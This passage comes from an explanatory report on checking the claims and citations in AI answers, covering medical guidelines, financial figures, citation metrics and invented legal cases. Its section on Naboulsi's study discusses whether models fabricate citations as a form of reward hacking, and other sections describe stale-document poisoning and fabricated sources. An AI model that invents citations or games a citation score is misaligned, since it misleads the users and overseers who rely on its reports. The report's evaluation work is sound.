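| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 |
| The claim was consistent with the guideline and the verifier was wrong | 235 |
| The claim was correct according to another source | 50 |
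| The claim followed a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Between 44.7% and 50.6% of flags were correct, depending on the search method. The best results came from searching short passages within the relevant guideline and section. These rates are low partly because GPT-5.4 made few errors, which lowers any verifier's precision. Using a stronger verifier had limited benefit. When Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the same claims, it rejected 234 of the 284 genuine errors but also 113 of the 235 claims that the first verifier had wrongly flagged. Acting only on claims that both models rejected would have raised precision from 47% to 61% but let 50 real errors through.

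The check also missed many errors. After grouping repeats, the audit found 59 distinct errors, and a single run caught 35.6% to 41.2% of them. Three runs together caught 71% to 80%. True recall must be lower, because the 59 include only errors that at least one run flagged. But each run seems to have started from a newly written answer, so some of the errors a run "missed" may not have been in its answer. Each run costs under two cents, so repeating the check is affordable, but it also produces more false flags.

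Correction fixed 38 of the 59 errors cleanly. It also introduced new errors, mostly where the verifier had been wrong. When the verifier rejects a correct threshold, for example, the writing model has to change it. Correction had introduced 17 (35%) of the 49 genuine errors still flagged in the final answers. Another 27 flagged claims in those answers had never been wrong.

Masimov and colleagues report that genuine errors remained in 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%), which they describe as roughly a tenfold reduction. That figure compares 284 claims with 32 answers. Counted in claims, the reduction is about sixfold, from 284 to 49.

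The 1.7% covers only errors that the verifier still flagged at the end. To estimate how many it had missed, the physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated an error rate of 3.2%, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%. At that rate, about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims would be wrong, or roughly one for every four answers. All five errors were small discrepancies, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170.

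One physician made all the clinical judgements, and a newer verifier might do better. The study is still good evidence that a support check removes many errors, but an answer that passes the check can easily contain others.

### Different checks for different financial claims

Small numerical errors are also common in finance, where a program can often recalculate the figure. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) sorts claims about company reports into six types and checks each type differently.

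| Type | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | "Total revenue was $42.3 billion" | Match the value to a table cell |
| Temporal | "Revenue declined in Q3 2024" | Compare the period |
| Entity | "The CFO is Jane Smith" | Match the name to the role |
| Comparative | "Revenue grew 15% year-over-year" | Redo the comparison |
| Regulatory | "Per SEC Rule 10b-5 requirements" | Look up the rule |
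| Computational | "Gross margin was 62.4%" | Recalculate from the formula |

For gross margin, the software finds revenue and the cost of goods sold in the company's tables, subtracts the cost from revenue and divides the result by revenue. If revenue was $100 million and the cost was $41.9 million, the margin was 58.1%, so the claim of 62.4% fails the check. This claim would be hard to check with an entailment model because no sentence in the report gives the margin. The software has 47 formula templates and allows a 0.5% difference for rounding.

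Guo and colleagues tested the system on 1,200 answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, with claims labelled by financial experts. Their verifier, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, had an F1 score of 91.4%. GPT-4o scored 95.0%, and the best competing method scored 79.1%.

The full FinGround system also rewrites claims that fail. Across three sets of financial questions, 4.1% of its claims were unsupported, compared with about 19% for GPT-4o. Better search explains part of the difference. When both systems used the same search on one set, the rates were 3.6% for FinGround and 11.3% for GPT-4o. FinGround's answers were no more accurate overall, however, at 71.2% compared with 71.9% for GPT-4o. Deleting failed claims instead of rewriting them lowered FinGround's accuracy to 63.8%.

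The verifier's weaknesses resemble those in cardiology. It caught only 71.4% of errors in which the wrong number was within 5% of the right one, and Guo and colleagues advise having a person check every figure if small errors matter. Words such as "approximately" caused about half of the false flags. In a four-week trial, 24 analysts ran 1,847 queries and reported 27 missed errors, more than half of them in calculated figures. They most valued explanations that set the two numbers side by side, such as "Source says $4.2B but answer says $4.8B". The models are from 2024, but recalculating a margin works the same way for any model's answer.

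### Deleting, replacing or rewriting a failed claim

When a claim fails the check, the software can delete it, replace it with a sentence from the source or ask a model to rewrite it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared these three methods on 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged. One answer said, "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source mentioned the possible prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both details, while a rewrite kept the supported one: "She could face 15 years in prison."

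Three language models then judged whether each repaired answer still contained unsupported content.

| Repair | Claims kept | Still faulty (Qwen-2.5) | Still faulty (Llama-3.1) | Still faulty (Gemma-2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94% | 91% | 99% |
| Delete | 62% | 54% | 65% | 95% |
| Replace, or delete if that fails | 72% | 62% | 69% | 96% |
| Rewrite, then replace or delete | 79% | 65% | 71% | 98% |

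All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, with deletion removing the most unsupported content and rewriting keeping the most text. The size of the effect is much less certain, because Gemma-2 flagged nearly every answer as faulty whatever the repair, and the judges also flagged 74 to 98% of the unrepaired answers that human annotators had marked as clean.

The verifier also caused unnecessary edits. Measured against the human annotations, it found 85.8% of the unsupported claims, but only 40.1% of its flags were correct. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the answers that the annotators considered clean. Nobody rated whether the repaired answers were more useful, and the amount of text kept is a poor substitute for such ratings. In one case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with a sentence about its menu, and this counted as retained content.

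Deleting the eighth claim from the bakery answer would be dangerous. The answer would not mention the supplier's chance to fix the problem, and the junior lawyer might assume there is none. Rewriting the claim to quote the clause is better, provided the verifier checks the new sentence. The model also needs to see the clause when it rewrites the claim. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews tests in which models reconsidered their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes kept their errors or added new ones.

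### Declining for lack of evidence

The assistant should not answer a question that its sources do not settle, even if the scope check has allowed it. When a claim has no evidence, Guo and colleagues treat it as unverified, search again and rewrite the claim, because accepting it by default would treat missing evidence as agreement. If the second search also fails, the assistant should tell the user what it could not find.

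The assistant should usually decline only part of the question. If the search finds the contract and a letter mentioning an amendment, but not the amendment itself, the assistant can still describe the late deliveries and the grounds for ending the contract. It should add that the amendment exists and that it cannot confirm the notice period.

Mohammadi tested this behaviour with three-part questions on subjects such as university admission, giving the models material that often covered only some of the parts. Without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Telling the models to answer only from the material and point out any part it did not cover cut these rates to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama. With this instruction, Llama also withheld 7% of the answers that the material did contain. The test had only 30 cases,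 all written by one person, but the effect is large and the instruction is easy to add.

The errors that remained were mostly exaggerations, such as changing "most programmes require 6.5" to "the score needed is 6.5". When Haiku 4.5 judged its own answers to covered parts, it flagged an added claim of this kind in 2% of them. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 17% of the same answers. A deployer that uses a lenient judge may therefore conclude that the problem has gone away.

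Extra searches can make a model less likely to respond that it doesn't know. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) asked 27 models 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft, 300 of them about features too new to appear in the searchable documents and, by design, too recent for the models' training. In 38 of 40 configurations, models responded that they didn't know more often with one search than with none. Letting them choose to search up to twice more made this response less frequent in 30 of the 40, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. A deployer that allows extra searches should therefore have a separate verifier check the result, since the model may too readily treat what it finds as enough to answer the question.

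Some models answered that the new feature did not exist. When asked about copper horse armour, Qwen3 32B replied that it was "not a recognized item in the game" and would give no protection. The law firm's assistant could similarly tell the junior lawyer that the contract has no amendment, when the search has only failed to find one. Newer and larger models were not reliably better at answering that they did not know.

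A check before generation can also help. *Sufficient Context* (2024) used a model to judge whether the retrieved text was enough to answer the question, and used signals like this to decide when to answer. This reduced hallucinations by 2 to 10% among the questions the models answered. The gain is modest, and the models tested are now old.

Declining can also be a mistake. In CLAIMGATE's test, the system wrongly reported that the sources did not cover 23 claims, and 13 of those errors followed a failed search. If failed searches often lead to such errors, improving the search will help users more than changing the threshold for declining.

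### Outdated and incorrect sources

A support check cannot detect an error in the source. If the search returns the bakery's original contract without the amendment, the model will write "30 days", the verifier will find "30 days" in the contract, and the claim will pass. The cardiology check worked as well as it did because the researchers had verified every table in current guidelines by hand.

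An outdated document can make a model abandon a correct answer. For *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed in medicine, law, software and platform policy. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly by itself, but got 74 of those wrong after receiving one outdated document. Instructions to trust the document raised the share of correct answers overturned from 30% to 66% for a Llama model and from 37% to 75% for a Qwen model. The instruction that nearly ended unsupported claims in Mohammadi's test could therefore make an assistant more likely to repeat outdated rules.

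Ahmed and colleagues asked models about 50 rules that had since changed, once as of a date before the change and once as of a date after it. Most models hardly adjusted their answers when only the date in the question differed. When the prompt also stated when the old rule had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The smaller models improved less.

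The document store therefore needs to record when each rule took effect, what replaced it and where it applies. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) adds to this list the issuing authority and which documents outrank others. In the bakery's file, the chunk with the original notice clause could carry the note "replaced by the amendment from 1 March". Both the model and the verifier should receive that note, and the search should fetch the amendment whenever it fetches the clause.

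Always preferring the newest document can give the wrong answer in law, although it would be simpler. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) gives the example of a doctor accused of negligence, whose conduct a court may have to judge by the medical knowledge of the time. Likewise, if the bakery had given notice before the amendment took effect, the 30 days in the original contract would have been correct. FinGround does prefer the newest document when company figures conflict, but it also flags the conflict.

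## Requiring citations and checking them

The reader may never see the result of a support check, but a citation names a particular source, so the junior lawyer can look up the notice period there before the call with the bakery. A citation also gives the software a narrower test, because support for the claim has to come from the named source rather than from any retrieved document.

### What a citation rule can require

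An instruction to "cite your sources" leaves several details unspecified, and the deployer must decide them before software can check compliance. The law firm might decide as follows.

| Question | The firm's rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentences need a source? | Every statement about the law, the contract or past events | A notice period with no source |
| How exact is the pointer? | Clause or paragraph, with the words quoted | A link to a 60-page contract |
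| Which sources count? | Signed documents, letters and official legal texts | The assistant citing its own earlier summary |
| Which version? | The one in force on the date in question | The old 30-day notice clause |

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) found in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* that almost every sentence in a model's answer contained information that needed a source, so their benchmark, ALCE, expects a citation for every sentence. They divided their sources into 100-word passages, partly because people can verify a short passage more easily than a whole web page.

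Some claims can't be traced to a single passage. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) describes a system for drafting scientific papers that treats claims from the literature separately from claims based on the user's own results, and links each reported number to the approved evidence behind it. The law firm's assistant could support "The contract has 22 months left" in a similar way, by citing the clauses that give the start date and the three-year term and showing the subtraction.

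### Three ways to produce citations

The simplest way to require citations is to number the retrieved passages and instruct the model to cite them as it writes. Because the model generates the citations just as it generates the rest of the answer, it can cite a passage number or web address that doesn't exist, or attach a real one to the wrong sentence.

Alternatively, the software can attach citations by finding the passage that best matches each finished sentence. The source then always exists, but the sentence may have come from the model's training data and merely resemble the passage. Gao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer factual questions without documents and attached citations afterwards. The sources fully supported 26.7% of the sentences, compared with 73.6% when the model had five passages in its prompt and cited them itself. The answers were about equally accurate in both cases.

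Later work evaluates this method more favorably. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches across four datasets, mostly with Llama-3.1-8B. Human reviewers found that the evidence backed every claim in 78% of answers with citations attached afterwards and 69% of those with citations the model wrote as it answered. They also found invented or out-of-collection citations in 37% and 41% of these answers, respectively, and both rates are far too high for a law firm. Giving the model retrieved documents mattered more than whether citations were added during or after writing.

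*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a closer comparison, in which a small add-on model added citations to answers that a larger model had written from the passages. With answers from Llama-3.1-70B, the add-on's citations fully supported fewer sentences (54.8% against 61.4%), but more of its citations were useful (65.9% against 58.1%). Adding citations afterwards therefore seems workable if the answer was written from the documents.

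In a third method, the system returns the exact passage. Anthropic's *Citations* documents such a feature for its Claude models. The software splits each document into sentences, the model marks the ones it relies on in a fixed format, and the software converts the marks into locations and copies out the text. A location is a range of characters in a plain text file, a range of pages in a PDF, or a numbered block if the deployer has already divided the document. Willison credits Matt Yeung with the name "deterministic quoting" for having software copy the quotation so that the model cannot alter it.

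A May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* guarantees that the pointers are valid, which rules out invented sources, but an exact quotation can still fail to support the sentence it accompanies. Scanned documents without extractable text, which may include a firm's old signed contracts, cannot be cited. The service also doesn't guarantee a citation for every value in a requested list, such as dates and amounts, so Anthropic advises deployers to check that each value has one.

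### Three tests of a citation

Software can test whether a cited source exists and opens, whether it is on topic, and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Each test is harder than the one before, and passing an easier test is weak evidence that the citation will pass the next.

When the sources are in a private document store, a fixed rule can confirm that a cited source exists by looking up its identifier among the chunks in the prompt. When they are on the web, the software has to request the page. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) requested the pages cited by ten models and research agents from 2025 or earlier, and found that 5 to 18% of the addresses didn't open. They then looked for each failed address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy showed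 that the address had once been real. The addresses without one, 3 to 13% of all citations, had probably never existed, although the archive misses some real pages.

A dead link to a page that once existed suggests an outdated search index, while an address with no archived copy suggests that the model made it up. For four of the OpenAI models, none of the failed addresses had an archived copy.

Rao and colleagues also gave models a link checker and let them replace bad links before answering. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 0.6% figure may be too low, because the paper's breakdown of GPT-5.1's final links lists 1.8% as probably invented. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, often proposed the same bad links after the checker rejected them.

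The checker could not classify 10 to 20% of the final links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. Of 600 of these opened in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked. But in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), a manual check of 35 references that software could not resolve found that 16 were fabricated and only 4 definitely existed.

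The topic test catches a citation to the flour supplier's price list after a sentence about notice periods. But it would accept the contract's original notice clause as a source for "The bakery must give 90 days' notice", because the clause is on the same topic, even though it sets a 30-day period. Only the support test catches this error. It uses the same kinds of verifier as a check of the whole draft, but gives them only the cited passages. Court decisions need further tests, such as whether a higher court has overturned them.

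### Citation recall and citation precision

ALCE scores support in two ways. Citation recall is the share of sentences fully supported by their cited passages. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. Let φ(P, s) be 1 if the passages P, read together, support the sentence s, and 0 otherwise. ALCE uses a trained entailment model to compute φ.

A sentence has a recall of 1 if it cites at least one passage and φ(all its cited passages, s) = 1. Otherwise its recall is 0. A citation c is irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

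- φ(c, s) = 0, so the passage does not support the sentence alone
- φ(the other cited passages, s) = 1, so the sentence doesn't need it

A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. An answer's recall is the average over its sentences, and its precision is the average over its citations.

Suppose the assistant gives the junior lawyer four sentences. Clause 12 lets the bakery end the contract after three late deliveries in a year, and a letter of complaint lists four late deliveries.

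| Sentence | Cited passages | Recall | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier has delivered late four times this year. | Letter, amendment | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| These late deliveries entitle the bakery to end the contract. | Letter, clause 12 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| The bakery must give 90 days' notice. | Original notice clause | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| The supplier first has a month to put things right. | None | 0 | None |

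Citation recall is 2/4, or 0.5, and citation precision is 3/5, or 0.6. The letter alone proves the number of late deliveries, so the amendment is irrelevant to that claim. In the second row, the letter and clause 12 both count because both are needed to support the claim. If the assistant removed the amendment from the top row and cited it for the notice period instead of the old clause, recall would rise to 0.75 and precision to 1.

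Both scores are easy to exploit. Gao and colleagues note that an answer that copies the top search result and cites it gets almost perfect marks, so ALCE also measures whether the answer is correct and reads well. The scores also don't account for sources that the assistant should have cited but didn't. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* measured these omissions separately, using the reference lists of real papers as the standard. When its small model was given 1,500 characters of each retrieved source, the cited sources supported 58% of the model's cited claims, but the model cited only about 40% of the papers it should have.

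### Working links with unsupported claims

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the accounting firm PwC, shows the largest gap between the easy tests and the hard one. The study had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations on research questions drawn from a set of 130. A program extracted each cited sentence and fetched the source. An LLM judge decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows seven of the models, as tested by May 2026.

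| Model | Link works | On the topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |

All 11 closed models scored above 94% on working links and above 80% on relevance, but only 39 to 77% on support. A reader who opened a few links and skimmed the pages would have found little wrong. Their successors may do better, though Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2% on support, well below the older Opus 4.5.

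The exact percentages deserve some caution. The share of questions for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one-thirtieth, so each model probably answered about 30 questions, not all 130. The method is also stricter than ALCE in two ways. It tests each source alone, so the sentence about the bakery's right to end the contract would fail twice, against the letter and against clause 12. It also applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some the citation may not have been meant to support. Both choices lower the support scores but are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

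Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls, mainly web searches and page visits, two of the models could make.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by an average of 42 percentage points (62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6), while working links and relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models had too much material to combine accurately. Longer research may also lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

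By contrast, showing the model more text from each source seems to help. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, showing the model 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400 raised the share of supported claims from 45% to 58%. A deployer could try giving the model fewer sources but more text from each. The PwC study did not cover private document stores, so the law firm would have to run both experiments on its own files.

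### Finding the agent that introduced the mistake

Research systems often divide the work among several agents, each a model with its own instructions. Searchers collect and condense pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. A citation can go missing or end up on the wrong claim at any of these steps. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces each faulty sentence in the report back to the agent that introduced the fault.

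The method compares an agent's output only with the material that agent received. For each sentence in the output, an LLM judge first looks for supporting passages in that material. If it finds any, it checks whether they had citations and whether the agent kept those citations. If the agent did nothing wrong, the method repeats the test on the agent that supplied the passage. It distinguishes four errors, which could look like this in the bakery's case.

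| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The notes list four late deliveries and the agent writes "five" |
| Reliance on uncited input | The agent repeats a remark that had no source in the notes |
| Uncited output | The notes cite the amendment and the agent leaves the citation out |
| Insufficient citations | The claim needs the letter and clause 12, and the agent cites only the letter |

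Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to the three highest-ranked open-source systems on the public leaderboard DeepResearch Bench as of May 2026. In NVIDIA's AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes made when the right information was available. The researcher agent made mistakes more often, in 70.8% of its sampled sentences compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator, but many of its errors never reached the report. A deployer that tested each agent separately might therefore have fixed the researcher before the orchestrator.

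The other systems failed differently. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of the original sources. A rule specifying which sources count would catch this. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on a small model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often precise statistics attributed to sources that did not contain them.

Extracts from single documents were much more reliable, with errors in only 3.8% of AI-Q's. Hirsch and colleagues tried giving the orchestrator these extracts in place of the researcher's notes and, in a separate test, telling it not to use uncited information. Each change raised citation recall from 64.5% to just under 70% without making the reports worse. With 50 questions and standard errors of three to four points, the true gain could be much smaller. The judge also agreed with human reviewers on only 76% of 50 sentences, so the breakdown of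 where errors arose is approximate. Both changes are still worth trying because they take little effort.

### Why "cite everything" rewards weak citations

Suppose the law firm blocks any answer that contains a sentence without a citation. The four-sentence answer would be blocked because the sentence about the supplier's month to put things right has no citation. The sentence about notice would pass, even though it cites the wrong clause. The model could satisfy the rule by attaching any document to the uncited sentence. This would raise the share of sentences with a citation from 75% to 100%, but citation recall would stay at 50%.

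Asking models for citations can lead them to invent sources. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about court cases, science and medicine to open models of 8 to 72 billion parameters. Some were base models, trained only to continue text, and others were further trained as assistants. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of fabricated citations in the assistants. The effect was 47.8 percentage points greater than in the base models, and merely asking for a longer answer didn't account for it.

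Naboulsi also trained a scoring model on surface features of citations, without information on whether the sources existed. It scored the assistants' answers above the base models' 86% of the time because they cited more. Training that rewards well-cited answers without checking the sources could teach models to fabricate citations. However, the study did not vary the reward during training, and Naboulsi concludes that this explanation is possible but unproven. The assistants may instead have been following the instruction to cite. Either way, a deployer faces much the same problem of fabricated citations, though a model with retrieved documents in its prompt can cite those instead of inventing sources.

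The rule should therefore let the assistant leave a gap when it has no source. Jha and colleagues tested two commercial models on writing about real papers. When pressed to cover every topic, the models fabricated up to 25% of their citations and never pointed out missing evidence. When the rules restricted them to approved evidence and let them mark gaps with a placeholder, the models fabricated no citations and marked the gaps the researchers had planted. The law firm's assistant could write "No source found for this statement", and the software could treat that as a valid response and search again.

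A deployer scoring its assistant should count supported sentences rather than citations. Rao and colleagues found no sign that citing more made each citation more reliable. GPT-5.1 cited 46 URLs per question, and 8.5% of them failed to open, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cited 11, and 4.2% failed.

### Whether readers open the sources

Citations would be a useful safeguard even without automatic checks if readers routinely followed them, but few do. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and showed them answers with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were random links from other people's questions. Participants checked a citation on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%.

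People trusted answers more when they came with citations, even random ones, though valid citations raised trust further. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 people, representative of US adults, who read AI search answers on subjects such as vaccines and inflation. References raised trust by the same amount whether they were valid or invented. They also led people to click more and spend longer on the results.

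Asking people to assess the answers doesn't seem to change this much. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) told 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. Even on ChatGPT, where the students used references most, they clicked on only about 12% of the references, and their satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5.

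None of these participants faced professional consequences for a wrong answer, so a lawyer about to advise a client would probably check citations more often than they did. The firm can find out by logging how often its lawyers open the cited documents. Until it has that data, it should assume that many readers will take a citation as proof, and run the support test before showing them the answer.

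It can also make checking easier by printing the quoted clause next to the sentence that relies on it. The students hovered over references to preview them more often than they clicked, which suggests that people will read a source if it takes almost no effort. A junior lawyer who sees "30 days" in the quotation beside "90 days" in the answer can notice the discrepancy without opening the source.

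## Checking legal claims and the authorities they cite

The late deliveries give the bakery grounds to end its contract under clause 12, but the contract doesn't settle whether the bakery gave up that right by accepting the late flour. To answer that, the assistant has to cite statutes and court decisions, which lawyers call authorities.

An authority can fail to support a legal claim in several ways. It may not exist, or the claim may misstate it. A later court may have overruled it, which means rejecting the rule it set out. It may also apply only in another state or to events in another year. A support check can miss an overruled or inapplicable decision because the decision's text doesn't show what later courts did or whether the decision applies to the client's case.

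### Invented cases in court filings

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers whose brief in *Mata v. Avianca* cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of similar decisions from courts around the world. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

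*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It therefore leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed. It also over-represents countries that publish their court records. In October, the software vendor Vaquill counted 1,492 cases from the United States among the 2,184 then in the database.

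New cases have become less frequent this year. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. The latest figure may rise as more decisions reach the database. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and doesn't consider the total large. Courts notice a cited case that doesn't exist more easily than a real case that a lawyer has misdescribed, so the decline is weak evidence about subtler errors.

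Lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they used AI. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal. The lawyer said she had not used generative AI to write that part of the brief and could not explain where the cases came from, and the court did not determine their origin. It struck the citations and the arguments that depended on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026). Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 so that filings must verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*.

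Corrections need checking too. In June, Masnick (2026) described how lawyers for an American campaign group corrected a brief after a court caught them citing fake cases, but the corrected version contained more fake cases.

### Five errors in a case citation

The American case citation *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993) starts with the names of the parties. The decision begins on page 762 of volume 997 of a reporter, which is a published series of decisions, and the cited passage is on page 767. The parentheses show that a federal appeals court decided the case in 1993. Any of these details can be wrong, and so can the claim that the citation is supposed to support.

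*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton study, sorted the errors into five types based on problems that courts had discussed. The table gives an example of each from a real filing. The example of a wrong page number comes from a brief written before ChatGPT existed.

| Error | Example | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" matches no decision | Database lookup |
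| Mismatched name | The number given for *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Database lookup |
| Wrong page | A brief cites page 67 of a Supreme Court decision when the passage is on page 68 | Full opinion with official page numbers |
| Misquotation | A filing quotes *Chambers v. NASCO* on courts' power "to police themselves", in words the decision doesn't contain | Full opinion |
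| Misrepresented content | A filing cites *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about defamation claims that the decision doesn't contain | Full opinion |

*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) makes this division between lookups and full opinions in its summary. The last three types also need different methods. Once the opinion is available, an ordinary program can search it for the quoted words, provided it allows for brackets and omissions. An LLM judge or a lawyer has to read the opinion to decide whether it supports a proposition.

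A brief that passes the quotation test can still misstate the law, which is a worse problem. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case from November 2026 in which a lawyer responded to fabricated quotations by removing the quotation marks and leaving the false legal propositions in place. A program that checked only text inside quotation marks would have passed the revised brief.

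### Citing cases from memory

Liu and colleagues tested the common expectation that newer models would stop inventing cases. They gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They then looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations in a free database and a commercial one. A citation failed if the case didn't exist or if the name and number belonged to different cases.

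The share of citations that were false was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models and fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001). At that rate, a brief with 20 citations would contain 1.3 false ones on average. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

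GPT-5.1 is a year old, and the experiment covered only free default models, so current models may invent fewer cases. That would fit the fall in Charlotin's figures during 2026. But the rise after GPT-4o shows that a deployer can't assume each upgrade will reduce the problem.

Models are even worse at recalling which cases a court relied on. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models without search tools on 23,646 tasks built from 1,000 US court opinions. One type of task described a client's problem and asked for relevant authorities, with the cases cited in the original opinion as the answer key. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.80 out of 100.

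A real and relevant case counted as wrong if the court hadn't cited it, so 93% is not the share of its citations that were fake. But the models rarely admitted uncertainty. For 20 of the 21, more than 94% of low-scoring answers on the recall tasks named a specific case or citation. An instruction not to guess cut this figure from 100% to 62.7% for Llama-3.1-8B but barely changed it for Mistral-7B. It made none of the three models tested any better at finding the right case.

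The same models scored much higher when they had a citation to check. The best scores were 75.59 for spotting a wrong volume, page or reporter and 96.07 for judging whether a named case was the right authority. Chen and colleagues conclude that verification is easier than generation.

That is probably true, but these scores exaggerate the difference. In the first checking task, the judge awarded two points out of five for either a false alarm or noticing a real error without correcting it, so a model that reported an error every time and never corrected one would score 40. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 44.87, only slightly higher.

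In the published example of the second checking task, the opening sentence names the right case, but the question is about a different one. A model can detect that mismatch without any legal knowledge. This may be why Mistral-7B, a small and old model, had the highest score, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.37.

Two of the researchers work at the company Phala. Its summary, *LegalCiteBench @ ICML 2026* (2026), recommends finding authorities in legal databases and using models to audit them. The advice is sound, but testing it requires giving the auditing model access to a database.

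### Checking citations with search tools

Liu and colleagues ran such a test on 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, after planting errors in half of them. They added 300 statements by language models about what a case had decided, of which 258 were wrong. The 1,300 excerpts contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are faulty.

Five models then looked for the errors in 390 of these excerpts. Each worked once without tools and once as an agent that could search the web, read opinions and look up citations in CourtListener, a free database of US court decisions. The agent kept a running list of what it had confirmed, rejected or left open, and had up to 30 steps per excerpt.

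| Model | Recall without tools | Recall with tools | Precision with tools | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
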